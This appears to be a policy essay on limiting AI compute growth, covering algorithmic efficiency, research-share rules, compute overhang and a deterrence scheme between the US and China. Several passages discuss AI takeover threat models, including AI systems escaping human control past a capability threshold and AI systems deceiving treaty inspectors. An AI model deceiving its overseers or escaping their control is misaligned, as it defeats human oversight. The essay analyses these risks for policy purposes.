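Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to slow the growth of compute, AI models would keep improving, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms. Effective compute takes in both chips and algorithms, and in orders of magnitude (OOMs) their growth rates add up:

yearly growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute + algorithmic gain

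*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates the algorithmic gain. They put the results of many AI tests on one scale of capability, and used data on training compute to separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, a gain of 0.78 OOM a year.

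Suppose the physical compute in the largest training runs would otherwise grow by 0.5 OOM a year, as it did when Nardo proposed the growth-rate cap, and the cap slows it to 0.2. Growth in effective compute then falls from 1.28 OOM a year to 0.98, or from about 19-fold to between nine- and tenfold. The cap removes 60% of the physical growth, but the same progress takes only about 30% longer, so three years of progress takes just under four. Even a complete freeze on the size of training runs would make it take only about 64% longer.

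### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Both inputs are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' earlier work put the algorithmic gain at about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, using models from 2023 to 2025. The table shows how many times longer the same progress would take if a cap slowed physical growth from each of three starting rates to 0.2 OOM a year.

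| Algorithmic gain a year | Physical growth was 2.5-fold a year | 3.2-fold (0.5 OOM) | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 1.44 | 1.74 |
| 6-fold | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.51 |
| 16-fold | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| 60-fold | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

The highest estimates probably overstate how fast the leading companies advance. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Followers can copy methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, which the leaders can't do. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall AI progress. Their share is 61% in the example with a sixfold gain.

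Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. According to Scher and colleagues, the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a ceiling at that level would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

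The disclosure covers most but not all of the models, so Anthropic may have used more compute for its best ones. But the company thinks the figure should change how governments regulate. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some strong models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead since June 2026. McCandlish attributes many recent capability gains to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

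A sixfold yearly gain would weaken a fixed ceiling on training runs much faster than the threefold gain that Scher and colleagues assumed. In five years, a run at their ceiling of 10^24 operations would match a run of almost 8 × 10^27 operations today, which is about 16 times the size of the largest runs of 2025.

Better algorithms would also make inspection harder, because smaller clusters could train capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, points out that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model today needs 10^26 operations, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed would take almost 80 years to train one. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after three years the same cluster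 could reach today's capability in about four and a half months. Scher and colleagues think that governments would struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 H100s, though anyone using one would be matching a three-year-old model.

Some researchers would therefore prefer to limit something closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Better algorithms and more compute both reduce the loss, so a limit on loss would restrict progress from both. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, who thinks this makes loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

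Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might make models harder to align with what people want. A limit on pretraining compute could have the same effect.

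### Research on algorithms also needs compute

The calculation so far uses the same rate of algorithmic progress under any limit. But researchers test new ideas by training models, which requires chips. A limit on all compute would slow this research, while a limit on the size of single training runs would have little effect on it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which algorithms improve only through experiments. They write A for the algorithmic multiplier and E for the compute that developers spend on experiments. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

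A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where λ sets how much extra experiments help and β how much harder new ideas become to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a growth rate of λ ÷ β times the growth rate of that compute. When compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too, and so overall progress halves.

In the original example, a cap that slowed all research compute from 0.5 to 0.2 OOM a year would then reduce the algorithmic gain in the same proportion, from 0.78 to 0.31. The same progress would take 2.5 times as long, instead of 1.3 times. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which algorithmic progress depends partly on the number of researchers. The table includes a case where researchers and experiments matter equally and where the research workforce keeps growing as fast as compute did before the cap.

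| What the cap slows | Physical growth (OOM a year) | Algorithmic gain (OOM a year) | Time needed for the same progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Training runs only | 0.20 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| All compute, if research needs experiments and researchers equally | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| All compute, if research needs only experiments | 0.20 | 0.31 | 2.5 |

The design of a limit may therefore matter more than its rate. The same 0.2 OOM a year lengthens the timetable by 30% when it applies to the largest training run and could lengthen it by 150% when it applies to the stock of chips. The full effect would take time to appear because research would still benefit from earlier growth.

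The evidence for the model is suggestive but limited. It predicts that, with algorithms held constant, each doubling of training compute lengthens the tasks an AI model can complete by a fixed proportion. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but share the same methods. A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had used the compute. But two families is a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

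Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to a slowdown that OpenAI had forecast. OpenAI expected its spending on compute to keep rising at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They measured progress by METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a person. The time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. The researchers estimated that the slowdown in compute would delay this until 2033, and that it would delay completing such tasks 80% of the time by seven years.

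A treaty could produce delays like these only if compute is the sole constraint on research, as the model assumes. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so fast that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. People who worry most about losing control of AI tend to think such an explosion is possible. If AI systems can replace many of the experiments as well as human researchers, by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones, the effect of a compute cap would move back towards 1.3.

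Some evidence suggests that labor alone cannot speed up AI progress much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools which make engineers 1.6 times as fast speed up overall progress by only 15% to 20%, partly because experiments still need compute. Many algorithmic improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so limiting the size of runs would forfeit some of the gains from research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this would hold back such an explosion but guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months.

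### Projections for share rules

The AI Futures Project has modelled limits on the share of compute that a company may use to make its models more capable. Its forecasters allow for AI systems that speed up AI research. Larsen and Dean estimated in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026) that capping the share used for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers.

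A delay of a year roughly matches simple arithmetic. Cutting research's share of the company's compute from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its research compute would return to the original amount after about 19 months. A constant share sets research compute back once, and it then grows as fast as before. Under a growth-rate cap, the delay keeps getting longer, so a cap might gain little time in its first year but more than a share rule over a decade.

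The stricter version that the AI Futures Project proposed in the summer would leave 5% of compute for capability research. The project assumed that companies would start following it once AI could fully automate software engineering, which team members expected to happen between 2027 and 2030. The project thinks domestic limits could gain at most a year or so before China caught up, while an international agreement might gain years or decades.

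These projections come from people who favor a slowdown, and depend on how they expect AI research to accelerate. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail. But any bias they have should lead them to exaggerate what a share rule can do, and they still conclude that a year's delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

### What happens if the limit ends

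A limit on how companies use their compute can leave them with a large reserve of chips. Under the 5% rule, most chips would be serving customers, and a company that stopped following the rule could multiply its research compute twentyfold without buying more chips. A cap on training runs could also leave a large reserve if companies kept adding chips. A limit on companies' total compute would leave a much smaller reserve, because companies that wanted more compute would first have to get the chips made.

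*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, applies this concern to *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the United States and China stop improving their software around 2030 but keep building chips. Total compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

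The same estimate gives a rough idea of the danger under other limits. If software progress stopped for five years while the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, an explosion afterwards would be about 25 times faster than one today. It would be five times faster if the stock grew 58% a year, and chips would not speed it up at all if the stock were frozen. Relative limits and deferred peaks let total compute keep rising, so they are riskier in this respect than an absolute cap on chips.

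Unused algorithms add to the reserve. In *AI 2040*, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and the countries in the agreement decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could start using the forbidden algorithms almost immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute to attempt an explosion, so there would be more parties to monitor.

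Plan A would deter cheating through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centers would be in Canada and would need messages from the United States. If either country caught the other cheating, it could stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centers, so neither should expect to gain from breaking the agreement.

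Forethought doubts that either government could rely on this arrangement. If an explosion might take only days, inspectors would have to detect a violation within hours, even though the violator might have millions of expert-level AI systems trying to deceive them. The other side would then have to destroy the data centers before the violator could copy its models elsewhere or send troops to defend them. The violator might also have already disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism.

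The most serious doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim of a violation from acting, since China would know that if it attacked American data centers, it would lose its own. To stop the violator permanently, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which require a much smaller sacrifice.

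China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because doing so would weaken its own position in the race that followed. In the scenario, China holds 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States holds 35%. Each country also stores chips beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the agreement, so China has 8% of the stored chips and the United States has 80%. If all the other chips were destroyed, China would go from having a little over half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

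Forethought raises the possibility of removing the hesitation by letting AI systems attack automatically when they detect a violation. But a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies, and Bessent says the two governments have just agreed that people should be involved in such decisions.

Forethought would prefer at first to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which is the reverse of Plan A. If this proved unsafe, governments could still add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips and factories they had already paid for. However, better algorithms may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read, and stolen algorithms are much easier to hide than data centers. Forethought is unsure which order is safer and remains broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

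How much the overhang matters depends on what would have happened without an agreement. If an intelligence explosion was already almost certain to end in disaster, making it faster changes little. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, years of extra chips could create a new danger. But researchers might use those years to learn how to control advanced systems, in which case a fast explosion after 2040 could be less dangerous than a slow one in 2030.

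### Accumulated harm and thresholds

Warming depends on accumulated emissions, so even a late peak helps the climate. China's peaking pledge could be worth keeping even if the peak came too late to meet a particular temperature goal.

Some harms from AI may follow a similar pattern. Fraud, smaller cyberattacks and job losses probably grow as AI becomes more capable and more people use it, and slower compute growth would give societies more time to adapt. Loss of control could be different, because if systems become able to escape human control at some level of capability, most of the harm might follow from reaching that level once.

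Suppose this happens when the best model's effective compute is 10,000 times today's, or 4 OOM higher. No one knows the real figure. The table assumes that physical compute would otherwise grow by 0.5 OOM a year and that better algorithms will keep adding 0.78 OOM a year to effective compute.

| Limit on physical compute | Years until the threshold | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | none |
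| Growth slowed to 0.2 OOM a year from now | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Peak in year two | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Peak in year five | 3.1 | none |
| Freeze from now | 5.1 | 2.0 |

A peak in year five would come too late to help, because developers would have passed the threshold almost two years earlier. A peak in year two would delay them by only about nine months, because better algorithms would still get them to the threshold. Letting only the trailing power peak later would be less dangerous if that country were still far below the threshold, but the leader's models might then pass the threshold first.

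Uncertainty about the threshold makes late limits somewhat more useful, so a government that had missed its best opportunity would still have a reason to act. If the threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 10 OOM above today's level, developers without a limit would have a 64% chance of passing it within five years. Slowing physical growth to 0.2 OOM a year would reduce this to 49%. A peak in year five would not change the five-year figure, but it would cut the chance of passing the threshold by year seven from 89% to 79%.

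None of these limits stops developers from reaching the threshold eventually. Delay reduces the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, for example by improving security or learning to detect when a model is deceiving them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise wrote when calling for a slowdown in September 2026 that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

People disagree widely about how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. A delay of several months to a year could remove much of the risk if Amodei is right, but would remove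 only a little if Lifland is right, unless it led to a longer delay.

In an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI developed at full speed takes 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project imagines that American regulation based on regular risk assessments could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Part of the reduction would come from safer methods rather than extra time, so a rule that limited only compute would presumably achieve less.

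### Anthropic's six-week delay

One small slowdown came in late 2026, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

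In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but even double that would be under a week. Pretraining is only one part of development, and Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The company could keep improving algorithms, with help from its existing models, and start the later run with better methods.

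Delaying the use of new models for capabilities research had a larger projected effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for this purpose. Lifland estimates that if companies did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates assume that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous.

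The comparison fits the argument that research matters more than any single training run. A waiting period repeatedly interrupts the process in which each model helps build the next, while a pause in pretraining interrupts one step of it once. This suggests that regulators who limit compute should pay more attention to the chips and AI systems companies use for research than to the size of their largest training run.

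Two or three days is also an incomplete measure of what Anthropic achieved. If the company used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, that could matter much more than when a dangerous capability arrives. Whether it used the time well depends on its security and alignment work, which nobody outside the company can judge yet.

### Practice or false assurance

A limit too weak to reduce the risk much by itself could still prepare governments for a stricter one. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed, points out that the tools for slowing progress deliberately do not yet exist. A government that waits until it urgently needs them will have to invent them during a crisis.

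The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown would be good today, but all support trying a moderate one now to learn how to carry one out. They suggest starting with a requirement to devote 5% to 20% of compute to safety research. Larsen and Dean would first have companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, with an outside auditor to check them. Almost any later limit would require these records, and a company that wanted to slow down voluntarily could use them to prove to its competitors that it had done so.

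Modest limits could also set a precedent, as the American halt to nuclear testing did before the test ban treaty. China's climate pledges did become stricter, but that took sixteen years, which is probably far too long for AI.

The case against modest limits is that politicians may mistake them for protection. A government could truthfully announce that it had cut the growth of training compute by more than half while models still improved three quarters as fast as before, and voters would hear only the first figure. Companies would have reason to defend the existing rule against a stricter one, and regulators who had promised results might prefer to change the measurement, as China did with its carbon intensity.

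Poor measures make this more likely. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^26 operations failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a regulator relying on that threshold would have been focused elsewhere. In a comment published with the open letter, one supporter of pacing warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

To guard against false assurance, a government could publish with each limit the delay it expected and the level of capability that would require a stricter one. Independent evaluators could then test unreleased models as well as public ones to show whether progress had slowed, which compute figures alone would not reveal. If it hadn't, the government would have to tighten the limit or admit that it wasn't working. Making failures visible would also make the limits more useful as practice.
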